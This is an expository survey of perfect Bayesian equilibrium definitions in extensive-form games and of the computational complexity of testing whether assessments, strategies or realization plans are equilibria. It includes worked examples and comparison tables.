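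Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny defended consistent assessments in 1997, and Cao and Dang credit them with giving these assessments a natural interpretation. They used relative probabilities, which specify the odds between any two outcomes even if both have probability zero. Roughly, they showed that consistent assessments describe an outside observer who treats choices at different information sets as independent and repeated plays of the game as interchangeable. On this view, the sequences of mistakes are a compact way to describe such an observer, who need not think that anyone actually makes mistakes.

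Streufert removes part of the difficulty by using addition instead of sequences. Each action that the strategies never play gets a positive penalty, and every other action, including every chance move, gets a penalty of zero. A node's penalty is the sum of the penalties on the path to it. For any consistent assessment, penalties can be chosen so that the beliefs put positive probability on exactly the nodes with the lowest total in each information set. In the lamp game, the total penalty is always higher when two workers doze than when one does, so the manager can't believe that both dozed. The penalties determine which nodes can receive positive probability, but not how much each receives.

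Kreps and Wilson's definition does not carry over directly to an auction where bids can be any real number, because no strategy gives positive probability to every bid. Many economic models include continuous choices like this.

### Bayes' rule "whenever possible"

Applied papers often avoid these difficulties by requiring only that beliefs follow Bayes' rule "whenever possible". In the stop-or-continue game, this naturally means that player 3 should believe that player 2 chose d, because player 2 chooses d with probability 1 once player 1 has continued.

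*On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez, 2010) shows that the meaning is not always so clear. In its example, player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 sees the choice and replies with u or d. Player 3 moves after Uu, Ud or Du but cannot tell them apart. Their strategies are for player 1 to choose D and for player 2 to reply with d to either choice, so player 3 should never have to move.

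On one reading, Bayes' rule cannot be applied at player 3's information set because the set is reached with probability zero, so player 3 may believe anything. On a second, conditional reading, player 3 can still infer that if player 1 chose U, then player 2 replied with d, so Uu should have probability zero. Even this reading leaves the odds between Ud and Du open, because player 1 deviated in one case and player 2 in the other. González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez prefer the conditional reading but doubt that a precise version for all games would be used much, because it would probably be hard to work with and sequential equilibrium would always be stricter.

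They propose "simple PBE" instead, which extends the idea of a subgame. An information set I is regular if no later information set contains both nodes that follow I and nodes that do not. If I is regular, play from I onward can be treated as a separate game that starts with chance drawing a node of I according to the player's belief. An assessment is a simple PBE if it gives a weak PBE in every such game, including the whole game.

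Every simple PBE is subgame perfect and a weak PBE. In the stop-or-continue game, player 2's node is regular and play from there leads to player 3, so Bayes' rule requires player 3 to believe in d. The definition extends to games with a continuum of actions, but it does not restrict beliefs where information sets overlap. An example by Bonanno shows how much this can matter.

Player 1 chooses a, b or c. Choosing c ends the game with payoffs 1, 0 and 0. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. After a, or after player 2's move, player 3 chooses f or g, knowing only that player 1 did not choose c.

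| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| b, d | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| b, e | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 plays c, player 2 plays d and player 3 plays f, and player 3 is certain that the earlier moves were b and e. Given that belief, f is optimal for player 3, and d is optimal for player 2. Player 1 would get 0 from a or b, so player 1 chooses c. Player 2's node is not regular, because player 3's information set also contains the node after a. Simple PBE therefore allows player 3's belief, even though it contradicts player 2's strategy, as in the stop-or-continue game.

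If player 3 gives "b, e" no weight, g is better at both remaining nodes. Player 1 then chooses a, and everyone gets 2. Under the unreasonable belief, player 1 gets one unit less and each of the others gets two less. The strategies c, d and f are even subgame perfect, since the game's only subgame is the game itself.

### Actions that everyone observes

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (1991) avoids such complications by considering only multi-stage games with observed actions, in which the players move simultaneously at each stage and then see what everyone did. The only hidden information is each player's type, which is drawn at random at the start. Fudenberg and Tirole also assume the types are independent, so a player's own type gives no information about anyone else's.

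Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions*, summarizes their conditions on beliefs:

- Beliefs about the types of different players are independent of each other.
- From one stage to the next, beliefs about a player's type follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, even after an earlier surprise.
- Given the earlier history, only player i's own latest action can change the others' beliefs about player i's type.

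Economists call the last condition "no signaling what you don't know". Suppose player 1's type is private and player 2 makes an unexpected move. Player 2 knows no more about player 1's type than player 3 does, so the move should not change what player 3 believes about it. Battigalli points out that Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee this. If player 2's move had probability zero, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, and a minimal definition of PBE lets player 3's belief about player 1 change.

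The minimal definition in Battigalli's lecture lets players 2 and 3 disagree about player 1 after player 1 surprises them both, even if they started with the same prior. An analyst who objects can add common beliefs, independent updating or both, which Battigalli treats as separate assumptions. An earlier formal definition, which Harris and Townsend used in 1981 for a model of mechanism design, has a simpler rule that returns players to their priors about the others' types after an event to which Bayes' rule doesn't apply.

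Every sequential equilibrium of a multi-stage game with observed actions and independent types satisfies Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions for PBE. They prove that the two concepts coincide if each player has at most two possible types or if the game has only two stages. With more types and more stages, their PBE can be weaker than sequential equilibrium.

For example, suppose player 1 has three possible types, A, B and C, and makes a first move that only A was expected to make, so the other players become certain of A. At the next stage, A would play neither w nor z, while B and C would each choose between w and z with equal probability. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow the others to become certain of B if they see w and certain of C if they see z, because both moves had probability zero. Small mistakes cannot produce both beliefs, because they fix the odds between B and C before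 the second move. B and C play each move with the same probability, so seeing w or z leaves those odds unchanged. This difference could not arise with only two types, because there would be no such odds to track, or with only two stages, because there would be no later move at which the odds could change.

A conditional probability system closes this gap. It assigns every event a probability conditional on every nonempty event, including those with probability zero, so it would fix the relative odds of B and C. Watson reports a more general result, in which Fudenberg and Tirole show that their conditions are equivalent to Kreps and Wilson's when beliefs also come from such a system.

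### Independence beyond observed actions

Many games of current interest fall outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class. In one of Watson's examples, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither player sees it. Player 1 chooses an experiment, whose result can depend on the state. Player 2 sees the experiment and its result, then takes action 0 or 1. Player 2's payoff from action 0 is 0, and the payoff from action 1 is 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to take action 1.

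Player 1's best experiment always gives result 1 in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0. After that result, player 2 assigns probability 2/3 to state 1. Action 1 then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, so player 2 is just willing to take it. Player 1 gets the desired action with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Weak PBE also allows an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses an experiment that reveals the state completely and gets the desired action only half the time. Player 1 does not switch to the better experiment because, if its result were 1, player 2 would conclude that the state was certainly 0. Player 2 would then be treating the choice of experiment as evidence about the state, even though player 1 does not know the state. Sequential equilibrium would exclude this belief if the number of experiments were finite, but here there are infinitely many.

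Watson looked at ten articles with similar models published in the five leading general economics journals in 2022 and 2023. By his count, one did not formally define the PBE it used, and seven did not analyze a fully specified game. The usual analysis assumes that player 2 updates on the experiment's result and ignores that the choice of experiment was a surprise. Watson aims to provide a rule that justifies this assumption.

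He builds on an idea that Battigalli called strategic independence in a 1996 article, *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*. The idea is that what a player learns about one opponent's behavior should not affect beliefs that concern only another's. In Bonanno's game, player 3 learns that player 1 did not choose c. This gives no information about player 2, so player 3 should still expect player 2 to respond to b with d, and should assign probability zero to "b, e".

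The 1996 article makes this precise with a conditional probability system ζ over complete strategy profiles. Any such system obeys the chain rule

ζ(X | Z) = ζ(X | Y) · ζ(Y | Z), whenever X lies within Y and Y lies within Z.

Independence adds a further requirement for any group L of the game's information sets. If we know that the choices in L lie in one set and, separately, that the choices at all other information sets lie in another, then the probabilities of the choices in L must be the same as if we knew only the first fact.

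Battigalli proved that this condition is in general weaker than Kreps and Wilson's, but still guarantees that every equilibrium is subgame perfect. The two conditions are equivalent in games with observable deviators, where a surprised player can always tell who deviated, unlike the manager in the lamp game.

The drawback is the size of the system, which must give probabilities conditional on every nonempty set of strategy profiles. Watson judges that checking independence is about as hard as finding a suitable sequence of fully mixed strategies. Applied researchers have not adopted this approach.

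Watson's own condition, plain consistency, compares only a player's belief p at one information set with the same player's belief p′ at the next. Suppose p treats two parts of the strategy profile, L and M, as independent. The player then learns that the choices in L lie in a set E and that the choices in M lie in a set F. If F had probability zero, Bayes' rule cannot update the belief as a whole. Plain consistency nevertheless requires it for L if E had positive probability:

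p′(X) = p(X | E), for every set X of choices in L.

For example, suppose player 1 is certain to play a instead of b, while player 2, who does not see this choice, plays c, d and e with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 moves only if player 1 plays b and player 2 plays d or e. Although b had probability zero, player 3 can still use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about player 2's move, assigning probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 to d and 3/4 to e.

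The same reasoning determines player 2's belief in the experiment game. Player 1's unexpected choice gives no information about the state, so player 2 must start from a belief of 1/2 and update only on the experiment's result. In every PBE that satisfies this condition, player 1 chooses the best experiment.

Plain consistency can also be applied to infinite games, given some technical conditions. Analysts can limit it to the places where they need it, and a moderate version is enough to guarantee subgame perfection. Because of this flexibility, two papers that use "plain PBE" may impose different restrictions. Plain consistency also doesn't require different players to explain the same unexpected move in the same way.

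### Plausibility orders

Bonanno starts with a ranking of nodes instead of probabilities. A plausibility order ranks every node in the tree, with ties allowed, and follows three rules:

- No move leads to a node that is more plausible than the one before it.
- At every decision node, at least one action preserves plausibility, meaning that the next node ties with the current one. The same actions do so at every node in the information set.
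- Every chance move preserves plausibility.

An assessment is AGM-consistent if some plausibility order fits both its strategies and its beliefs. The strategies must give positive probability to exactly the actions that preserve plausibility. The beliefs must give positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes in each information set. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed a theory of how a rational person should revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them.

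Checking this often takes only a few comparisons. In the stop-or-continue game, player 2 plays d and not e, so the node after d is as plausible as player 2's node, and the node after e is less plausible. Player 3 must therefore assign probability zero to the node after e, however implausible it was that player 1 would continue. In Bonanno's own game, "b, e" ranks below "b, d" for the same reason. This excludes the strategies c, d and f, even though the information sets overlap in the way that made simple PBE fail.

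The order settles which nodes have positive probability, but not how much. Bonanno therefore adds a second requirement, that the assessment be Bayesian relative to the order. Consider all the decision nodes that tie at one level of plausibility and have positive probability under the players' beliefs. There must be a probability distribution ν over these nodes with two properties:

- If h′ follows h, then ν(h′) equals ν(h) times the probabilities of all moves from h to h′.
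- At an information set I whose most plausible nodes lie at this level, μ(h | I) = ν(h)/ν(I).

Bayes' rule thus applies again within each level, including levels that play should never reach. A PBE in Bonanno's sense is a sequentially rational assessment that meets both requirements. He proves that its strategies are subgame perfect and that every sequential equilibrium is such a PBE. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium and therefore a PBE of this kind.

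Konicki and colleagues adopt this concept for their algorithm and say it requires Bayes' rule throughout the tree. However, their formal definition requires AGM-consistency everywhere and Bayes' rule only at information sets that the strategies reach with positive probability. This is weaker than Bonanno's definition, and the difference can affect the result.

Suppose player 2 in the stop-or-continue game gets 1 from either action and chooses d with probability 0.9. AGM-consistency requires only that player 3 give both d and e positive probability. Let player 3 put 0.9 on e and choose R, so player 1 stops. This assessment is sequentially rational and satisfies the written definition of Konicki and colleagues. Bonanno's definition excludes it because Bayes' rule, applied within the level that contains player 2's node, gives d probability 0.9. In the subgame, player 3 would get 0.9 from L and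 only 0.1 from R, so the strategies are not even subgame perfect.

Bonanno's full definition is still weaker than sequential equilibrium. Bonanno (2014), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II*, shows this with another three-player game. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game with payoffs 1, 0 and 0. After a or b, player 2 chooses d or e without knowing whether player 1 chose a or b. Choosing d ends the game with payoffs 0, 1 and 0. After e, player 3 chooses f or g, also without knowing whether player 1 chose a or b.

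| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| a, e | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b, e | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 plays c, player 2 plays d and player 3 plays g. If called on to move, player 2 would be certain that player 1 chose a, and player 3 would be certain that player 1 chose b. Player 1 gets 1 from c and would get 0 from a or b. Player 2 gets 1 from d and expects 0 from e, believing that the play would then be "a, e, g". Player 3 expects 1 from g and 0 from f. The plausibility order ranks a as more plausible than b, but "b, e" as more plausible than "a, e". This is allowed because player 2's strategy never plays e, so choosing e can lower plausibility more after a than after b.

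Small mistakes cannot produce these beliefs. If player 1 plays a and b by mistake with probabilities α and β, and player 2 plays e by mistake with probability δ, the odds between a and b are α : β for player 2 and αδ : βδ for player 3. These odds are equal because player 2 cannot make the mistake more often after one move than after the other. Players 2 and 3 must agree on the odds in any sequential equilibrium, so this assessment is a PBE in Bonanno's sense but not a sequential equilibrium.

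In this game, d and g are still optimal if both players instead believe that a was played with probability at most 1/2. But if player 2's payoff after "b, e, g" were 3 instead of 1, player 2 would choose d only if they believed the probability of a was at least 2/3, while player 3 would choose g only if they believed it was at most 1/2. The strategies c, d and g would then still be part of a PBE in Bonanno's sense, but not of any sequential equilibrium.

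Bonanno identifies two conditions that together turn his PBE into a sequential equilibrium. One, choice measurability, requires numbers F(h) that represent the plausibility order, with higher numbers for less plausible nodes, such that an action a changes them equally at any two nodes h and h′ of an information set:

F(ha) − F(h) = F(h′a) − F(h′).

Here ha is the node that follows h after action a. Streufert's penalties have this property because each action has a single penalty, but the reversal between a and b lacks it. The other condition, uniform Bayesian consistency, applies the same idea to probabilities. It requires that a single distribution over all decision nodes fit the beliefs at every level, and that adding the same action to two nodes in an information set leave their relative probability unchanged. This rules out a PBE of the same game in which player 2 puts 3/4 on a but player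 3 puts only 1/4 on it, although that PBE satisfies choice measurability.

Like weak PBE, Bonanno's definition does not guarantee pre-consistency, because AGM-consistency allows even a single player to reverse a belief after their own unexpected action. Testing one action at a time is therefore not enough on its own. In Watson's numerical example, Bonanno's definition is also less restrictive than plain consistency, since it allows player 3 to hold any belief that gives both d and e positive probability.

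### How the definitions fit together

For finite games with perfect recall, the relationships are as follows, with each concept including all equilibria of the stricter ones before it:

- Sequential equilibrium, then PBE with strategic independence, then PBE with plain consistency, then subgame-perfect equilibrium.
- Sequential equilibrium, then Bonanno's PBE, then simple PBE. Every simple PBE is both a weak PBE and subgame perfect.
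- Weak PBE and subgame-perfect equilibrium each lie within Nash equilibrium, but neither includes the other.

Bonanno's conditions give exactly the Bayesian beliefs that simple PBE requires after a regular information set, and this determines simple PBE's place among the definitions. Neither Bonanno's PBE nor plain consistency implies the other. Plain consistency fixes the probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 in Watson's example, while Bonanno's definition does not. But Bonanno's definition uses one plausibility order for all players, which can force them to agree after an unexpected move where plain consistency lets them differ.

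The best definition to use depends largely on the structure of the game. A stricter rule has little benefit when a simpler one gives the same equilibria, and the standard definition of sequential equilibrium does not cover infinite games.

| Game | Suitable definition | Strength or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finite signaling game with one sender and one receiver | Weak PBE | Coincides with sequential equilibrium |
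| Finite multi-stage game with observed actions and independent types | Fudenberg and Tirole's PBE | Coincides with sequential equilibrium for two types per player or two stages |
| Finite game in which a surprised player can always tell who deviated | Sequential equilibrium, or PBE with strategic independence | The two consistency rules are equivalent |
| Game with continuous actions and few overlapping information sets | Simple PBE | Easy to apply, but allows unreasonable beliefs where information sets overlap |
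| Game in which one player chooses an experiment, mechanism or disclosure, including infinite versions | PBE with plain consistency | Prevents players from signaling what they do not know, but lets them explain a surprise differently |
| General finite game, checked by hand | PBE with a plausibility order, including the full Bayesian condition | Guarantees subgame perfection, but allows beliefs to reverse after an unexpected action |
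| General finite game that calls for independent mistakes and a shared explanation of surprises | Sequential equilibrium | Strictest of these rules, but inconsistency can be hard to prove |

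## Testing whether a proposed solution is an equilibrium

Testing a proposed solution to a large game requires a computer, and the difficulty depends on what the solution contains. It may be an assessment, which includes both strategies and beliefs, or it may contain only behaviour strategies. It may also be a realization plan, which lists the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own actions. If a player bets with probability 1/2 and later calls with probability 1/3, the plan lists "bet, call" with probability 1/6.

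The format of the proposed solution makes no difference when testing for Nash equilibrium. Once the strategies of everyone except player i are fixed, their moves work like chance moves, and player i faces a one-player decision problem. Working back from the end of the tree gives the highest payoff player i can get. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player already gets this maximum. Realization plans are enough for this calculation, because the probability of reaching an end point is the product of the players' sequence probabilities and the chance probabilities.

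The answers differ for the refinements, as the table shows. It assumes that all probabilities are fractions.

| Given | Question | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour strategies or realization plans | Is it a Nash equilibrium? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Assessment | Is it a sequential equilibrium? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Assessment | Is it a PBE in Bonanno's sense? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
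| Behaviour strategies | Do they belong to some sequential equilibrium? | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Realization plans | Are they subgame perfect? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Realization plans | Do they belong to some sequential equilibrium? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Checking a full assessment

Gatti and Panozzo (2012), in *New Results on the Verification of Nash Refinements for Extensive–Form Games*, gave a polynomial-time test for sequential equilibrium in games with any number of players. It checks sequential rationality and consistency separately. The earlier procedure, by Kohlberg and Reny, could take exponentially many steps.

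The rationality check works backward through the tree and tests one action at a time. Testing single actions is enough because any assessment that also passes the consistency check is pre-consistent.

Under definitions that do not guarantee pre-consistency, the check is longer but still takes polynomial time. For each information set I, it draws a node according to the belief at I, fixes the other players' strategies, and calculates the best payoff the player can get from there on. This is the Nash calculation with a different starting point. In Battigalli's guessing game, it finds the profitable plan of continuing and guessing A, which is missed by tests that change only one action at a time.

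For consistency, Gatti and Panozzo use a device from Kreps and Wilson's original article, which gives each action a whole-number label. The labels λ are the penalties from Streufert's account of consistency, and they must satisfy three conditions:

- λ(a) = 0 if a is a chance move or the strategy plays a with positive probability.
- λ(a) ≥ 1 if the strategy never plays a.
- In each information set, all nodes with positive belief have the same total label along their paths, and every other node's total is at least 1 higher.

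These are linear equations and inequalities, so linear programming can be used in polynomial time either to find labels or to prove that none exist.

The label λ(a) describes how rare a mistake action a is. If players take each unplayed action with probability proportional to ε^λ(a), a node whose path has labels totaling 3 is about ε times as likely as one whose labels total 2. As ε goes to zero, the belief concentrates on the nodes with the lowest total.

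Suppose the strategies in the stop-or-continue game are "stop, d, R" and player 3 is certain that player 2 chose e. Let x be the label on "continue" and y the label on e, both at least 1. The label on d is 0, so the totals at player 3's nodes are x after d and x + y after e. For player 3 to be certain of e, the labels must satisfy x ≥ x + y + 1, which would make y negative. No labels meet these conditions, so the assessment fails the test.

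A contradiction can also involve two information sets. In an example by Gatti and Panozzo, player 1 unexpectedly plays M or R. Player 2's belief at one information set requires λ(R) ≥ λ(M) + 1, and the belief at a later one requires λ(M) ≥ λ(R) + 1. Each belief is possible on its own, but the two inequalities cannot both hold.

Gatti and Panozzo also argue that their linear program produces whole numbers. They assume in their proof that each label enters only one of the equations for the totals, which is false when a player can take the same action at several nodes. The error is harmless because, if the labels are fractions, multiplying them all by a common denominator gives whole numbers that satisfy the same conditions.

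### Exact probabilities

The labels are a more serious problem. Their conditions depend only on which probabilities are zero, so they determine only which nodes can have positive probability. Gatti and Panozzo, however, treat the existence of labels as proof that the beliefs are consistent.

The test as written can accept an assessment that is not even a weak PBE. In the beer-quiche game, suppose both types drink beer and the receiver then believes that the sender is weak with probability 0.3, although Bayes' rule requires 0.1. Both nodes after beer have positive belief and a total label of 0, so the labels do not reveal the mistake. The rationality check does not reveal it either, because the receiver still prefers to defer at 0.3.

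Checking Bayes' rule on the path of play would catch this case, but similar errors can occur off the path. In Bonanno's game with actions a, b and c, suppose player 1 plays c, player 2 plays d and player 3 plays g, while player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to a and player 3 assigns it 1/4. This assessment satisfies every condition if a, b, e and the other unplayed actions are labeled 1, but it is not a sequential equilibrium.

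The solution is to find a positive weight w(a) for each unplayed action as well as a label. Let W(h) be the product, along the path to h, of the weights of the unplayed actions and the ordinary probabilities of all other moves. Any two nodes h and h′ with positive belief in the same information set I must then satisfy

μ(h | I) / μ(h′ | I) = W(h) / W(h′).

If suitable weights and labels exist, mistakes with probabilities proportional to w(a) · ε^λ(a) produce the beliefs μ as ε approaches 0. Conversely, every consistent assessment has such weights. In Bonanno's game, player 2's belief requires w(a)/w(b) = 3. The weight of e cancels for player 3, whose belief therefore requires w(a)/w(b) = 1/3, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

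Taking logarithms turns the conditions on the weights into linear equations, but a program can avoid rounding errors by working with the fractions themselves. Whenever the weights cancel out of a product of these ratios, the remaining fractions must multiply to 1, which exact arithmetic can check in polynomial time. Gatti and Panozzo's conclusion is therefore correct, but their test needs this additional step. Streufert notes that Kreps and Wilson's article and a 1997 article by Perea, Jansen and Peters both characterize complete consistent assessments, including the exact probabilities, and considers these results underappreciated.

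### The gap in Kreps and Wilson's proof

The label test depends on Kreps and Wilson's lemma that a set of actions and nodes can have positive probability in some consistent assessment exactly when suitable labels exist. If a consistent assessment could lack such labels, the test would reject some sequential equilibria.

The lemma is true, but its original proof has a gap, which Streufert demonstrated with a counterexample in 2006. All the theorems in Kreps and Wilson's article depend on the lemma. Streufert (2015) repaired the proof in *An elementary proof that additive i-likelihood characterizes the supports of consistent assessments*, using little more than Farkas' lemma, which states that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces a contradiction.

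Suppose an assessment is the limit of fully mixed strategies σᵏ and their beliefs, but has no labels. By Farkas' lemma, there is a list of pairs of nodes (s, t), possibly with repetitions, such that:

- The assessment requires s to have either the same total label as t or a lower one, and at least one pair requires a lower one.
- Every action appears equally often on the paths to the first nodes and on the paths to the second nodes.

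When we multiply the ratios r(t, σᵏ)/r(s, σᵏ) for all pairs in the list, the probability of every action cancels, so the product is exactly 1 for every k. But as k grows, the ratio goes to zero for each pair that requires a lower total, and to a positive finite number for each pair that requires a tie. The product must therefore go to zero, which contradicts its being 1 for every k, so labels must exist.

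In the stop-or-continue game, write C for the node after "continue", and Cd and Ce for the nodes after player 2's choice. Player 2 never plays e, so C must have a lower total than Ce. Player 2 always plays d, so Cd and C must tie. Player 3's certainty of e requires Ce to have a lower total than Cd. The three ratios multiply to

r(Ce)/r(C) × r(C)/r(Cd) × r(Cd)/r(Ce) = 1,

whatever the probabilities of mistakes are. Consistency would require the first and third ratios to go to zero while the second stays finite.

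### Tests for Bonanno's PBE

Konicki and colleagues provide separate tests for the three parts of Bonanno's definition. All three are fast, but each can accept an assessment that the definition excludes.

The first test checks sequential rationality by changing one action at a time, which is not enough without pre-consistency. In Battigalli's guessing game, a plausibility order can rank type A above type B when player 2 chooses whether to continue, but B above A after player 2 unexpectedly continues. The faulty assessment therefore passes all three tests. The longer rationality check fixes this problem.

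The second test checks that beliefs add up to 1 and follow Bayes' rule at every information set that the strategies reach. Like the written definition of Konicki and colleagues, it does not apply Bayes' rule within levels of plausibility off the path. It therefore accepts the earlier example, in which player 2 chooses d with probability 0.9 but player 3 assigns probability 0.9 to e.

The full requirement is easy to test. The test starts by giving one node a provisional weight of 1. If players reach a second node from it by actions that they play with positive probability, the second node's weight is the first's multiplied by the probabilities of those actions and of any chance moves in between. If two nodes in the same information set have positive belief, their weights must have the same ratio as their beliefs. When these rules reach no further nodes, the test starts again from a node that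 has no weight yet. The beliefs pass if no node receives two different weights. In the example, a weight of 1 on player 2's node gives 0.9 after d and 0.1 after e, which contradicts player 3's belief. The result is the same for every suitable plausibility order, because the rules connect only nodes that must tie in all of them.

The third test looks for a plausibility order. It first records the comparisons that the strategies imply between each node and the next, and among the nodes that follow the same decision node. It then goes through the information sets and checks the comparisons that the beliefs require. If a required comparison contradicts a recorded one, the test rejects the assessment. If the pair has no recorded comparison, the test adds the required one and moves on.

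The test correctly rejects the "stop, d, R" assessment because the first stage places Cd above Ce, while player 3's certainty of e requires Ce above Cd.

The test can wrongly accept an assessment if any move comes between the two players' choices. Suppose chance tosses a coin after player 2 moves, nobody sees the result, and it does not affect the payoffs. Player 3 now has four nodes. Suppose also that player 3's belief puts probability 1/2 on each of the two nodes that follow e. The first stage still records Cd above Ce, but it does not directly compare the nodes that follow the toss after Cd with those that follow it after Ce. The test therefore finds no contradiction when it adds the comparisons that player 3's belief requires. These comparisons do contradict the recorded one, because the coin toss leaves each node tied with the one before it. The other two tests also accept the assessment,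 even though the strategies are not subgame perfect.

Contradictions between different information sets can escape in the same way. Take Bonanno's game with actions a, b and c again, but suppose player 2 plays e for certain. If player 2 is certain of a and player 3 is certain of b, the required comparisons form a cycle:

a ranks above b, b ties with "b, e", "b, e" ranks above "a, e", and "a, e" ties with a.

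No ranking can satisfy all four comparisons. But each comparison concerns a different pair of nodes, so a test that checks one pair at a time cannot detect the contradiction. The procedure printed in Konicki and colleagues' paper has no step that derives the comparisons implied by those already recorded.

A cycle search determines whether a ranking exists. The search merges all nodes that must tie, draws an arrow from each merged group to every group that must rank below it, and checks for cycles. Streufert cites Kotaro Suzumura's 1976 theorem from social choice research, which shows that a complete ranking exists exactly when no cycle contains a strict comparison. For sequential equilibrium, Streufert uses the search as a quick preliminary test, because an assessment can have a ranking without having labels. AGM-consistency requires only the ranking, so the search is a complete test for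 it.

With these corrections, a program can check whether an assessment meets Bonanno's full definition in polynomial time for any number of players. Gatti and Panozzo's theorem does not establish this, because it concerns only sequential equilibrium. Every sequential equilibrium is a PBE in Bonanno's sense, so an assessment that passes their corrected test is such a PBE, but one that fails may still be. To check for weak PBE, a program only has to test Bayes' rule on the path of play and run the longer rationality check.

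### Strategies without beliefs

If a solution contains strategies but no beliefs, the test must also determine whether suitable beliefs exist. Gatti, Gilli and Panozzo (2016), in *Further results on verification problems in extensive-form games*, showed that this takes polynomial time for sequential equilibrium with two players. Their method adapts a test for quasi-perfect equilibrium, a refinement of sequential equilibrium in which each strategy must remain optimal when the other players make small mistakes.

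Gatti and Panozzo had introduced a version of the quasi-perfect test in 2012. To check player 2's strategy, it looks for suitable mistakes by player 1. It writes the probability of each of player 1's sequences as a polynomial

x(ε) = x₀ + x₁ε + x₂ε² + …,

which is positive for small ε if its first nonzero coefficient is positive. The test begins with the coefficients x₀, which must match player 1's actual strategy. It then uses one linear program for each power of ε to give positive coefficients to sequences that have had only zeros so far, while keeping player 2's strategy optimal. The strategy passes once every sequence has a positive first coefficient, and fails if a program makes no progress. Each successful step adds at least one sequence, so the number of programs cannot exceed the number of sequences by more than one. A separate search for mistakes by player 2 checks player 1's strategy.

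These conditions are linear when there are only two players. A player's own past actions do not affect their beliefs, so player 2's belief depends only on chance and player 1's mistakes. With a third player, player 2's belief also depends on that player's mistakes, so the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities.

Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements*, proved that deciding whether given strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium is NP-hard with three or more players. Their proof relies on the difficulty of computing player 1's minmax value, the lowest payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 if they randomize independently and player 1 responds optimally. Christian Borgs and colleagues had already shown that even approximating this value in three-player games is NP-hard.

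In *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, Miltersen (2008) takes a game in which everyone moves at once and gives each player an opt-out action that pays player 1 a fixed amount r. Players 2 and 3 always get 0, so they are willing to make any mistake.

The same idea works in a game tree built from any three-player simultaneous-move game G. Players 2 and 3 first choose simultaneously between opting out and playing an action from G. If either opts out, the game ends and player 1 gets r. Otherwise player 1, without knowing which actions they chose, either opts out for r or plays an action from G. If all three players' strategies are to opt out, player 1's information set is off the path, and the belief there must come from independent mistakes by players 2 and 3. Opting out is optimal for player 1 under some such belief exactly when the minmax value in G is at most r. A fast test of whether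 these strategies are part of an equilibrium would therefore also solve the minmax problem.

For example, suppose players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails, and player 1 gets 1 for correctly guessing how many chose heads. If players 2 and 3 choose independently, they can minimize player 1's expected payoff by each choosing heads with probability 2/3. The probability of two heads is then 4/9, as is the probability of exactly one. Player 1 can therefore expect at least 4/9 by guessing, so if r is 0.4, no sequential equilibrium has everyone opting out.

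Under Bonanno's PBE, by contrast, Player 1 may believe that zero, one and two heads each have probability 1/3, so guessing has an expected payoff of only 1/3 and opting out is optimal. No independent choices produce these probabilities, but a plausibility order can place all four combinations of heads and tails at the same level, and Bayes' rule does not restrict their relative probabilities within that level. Weak PBE also allows this belief. If beliefs may be correlated in this way, finding one that makes opting out optimal is an easy linear problem.

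The hardness proof therefore applies to sequential equilibrium and to PBE with strategic independence, but not to Bonanno's PBE. For weak PBE, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with any number of players. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs on the path, and linear programming can search for a suitable belief at each unreached information set separately. For Bonanno's PBE, the beliefs can't be chosen separately because they must all fit one plausibility order, and none of these results establishes the complexity of the problem.

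Hansen (2017), in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements*, determined more precisely how hard the problem is for sequential equilibrium. With three or more players, it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Complexity theorists call such problems ∃R-complete, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the three-player minmax problem among them. Every problem in NP reduces to the sequential equilibrium problem, but nobody has shown that this problem is itself in NP. Suitable mistakes may exist without a short exact description that a computer could check quickly. Hansen also notes that the 2010 article omitted a crucial point of its reduction.

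### Realization plans

A realization plan doesn't specify what a player would do at information sets that the player's own strategy avoids. An action's probability is the probability of the sequence ending with that action divided by the probability of the sequence before it, which is 0/0 at those information sets. Testing for equilibrium therefore requires determining whether some choice of the missing action probabilities makes the strategies an equilibrium.

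Gatti and Panozzo show that this is hard even for subgame perfection with two players. In their game, player 1 first chooses L or R. L ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 1. After R, player 2 chooses l, which also gives each player 1, or r, which leads to Γ, a simultaneous-move game between the two players with arbitrary payoffs. The plans put probability 1 on L and l, so they don't specify either player's strategy in Γ.

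The plans are a Nash equilibrium whatever strategies fill the blanks, because neither player can reach Γ by changing strategy alone. Subgame perfection also requires a Nash equilibrium inside Γ, and player 2 must be willing to choose l instead of entering Γ. The plans are therefore subgame perfect exactly when Γ has a Nash equilibrium that gives player 2 at most 1. To show that this is hard to decide, Gatti and Panozzo cite a 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that finding Nash equilibria with certain properties is NP-complete.

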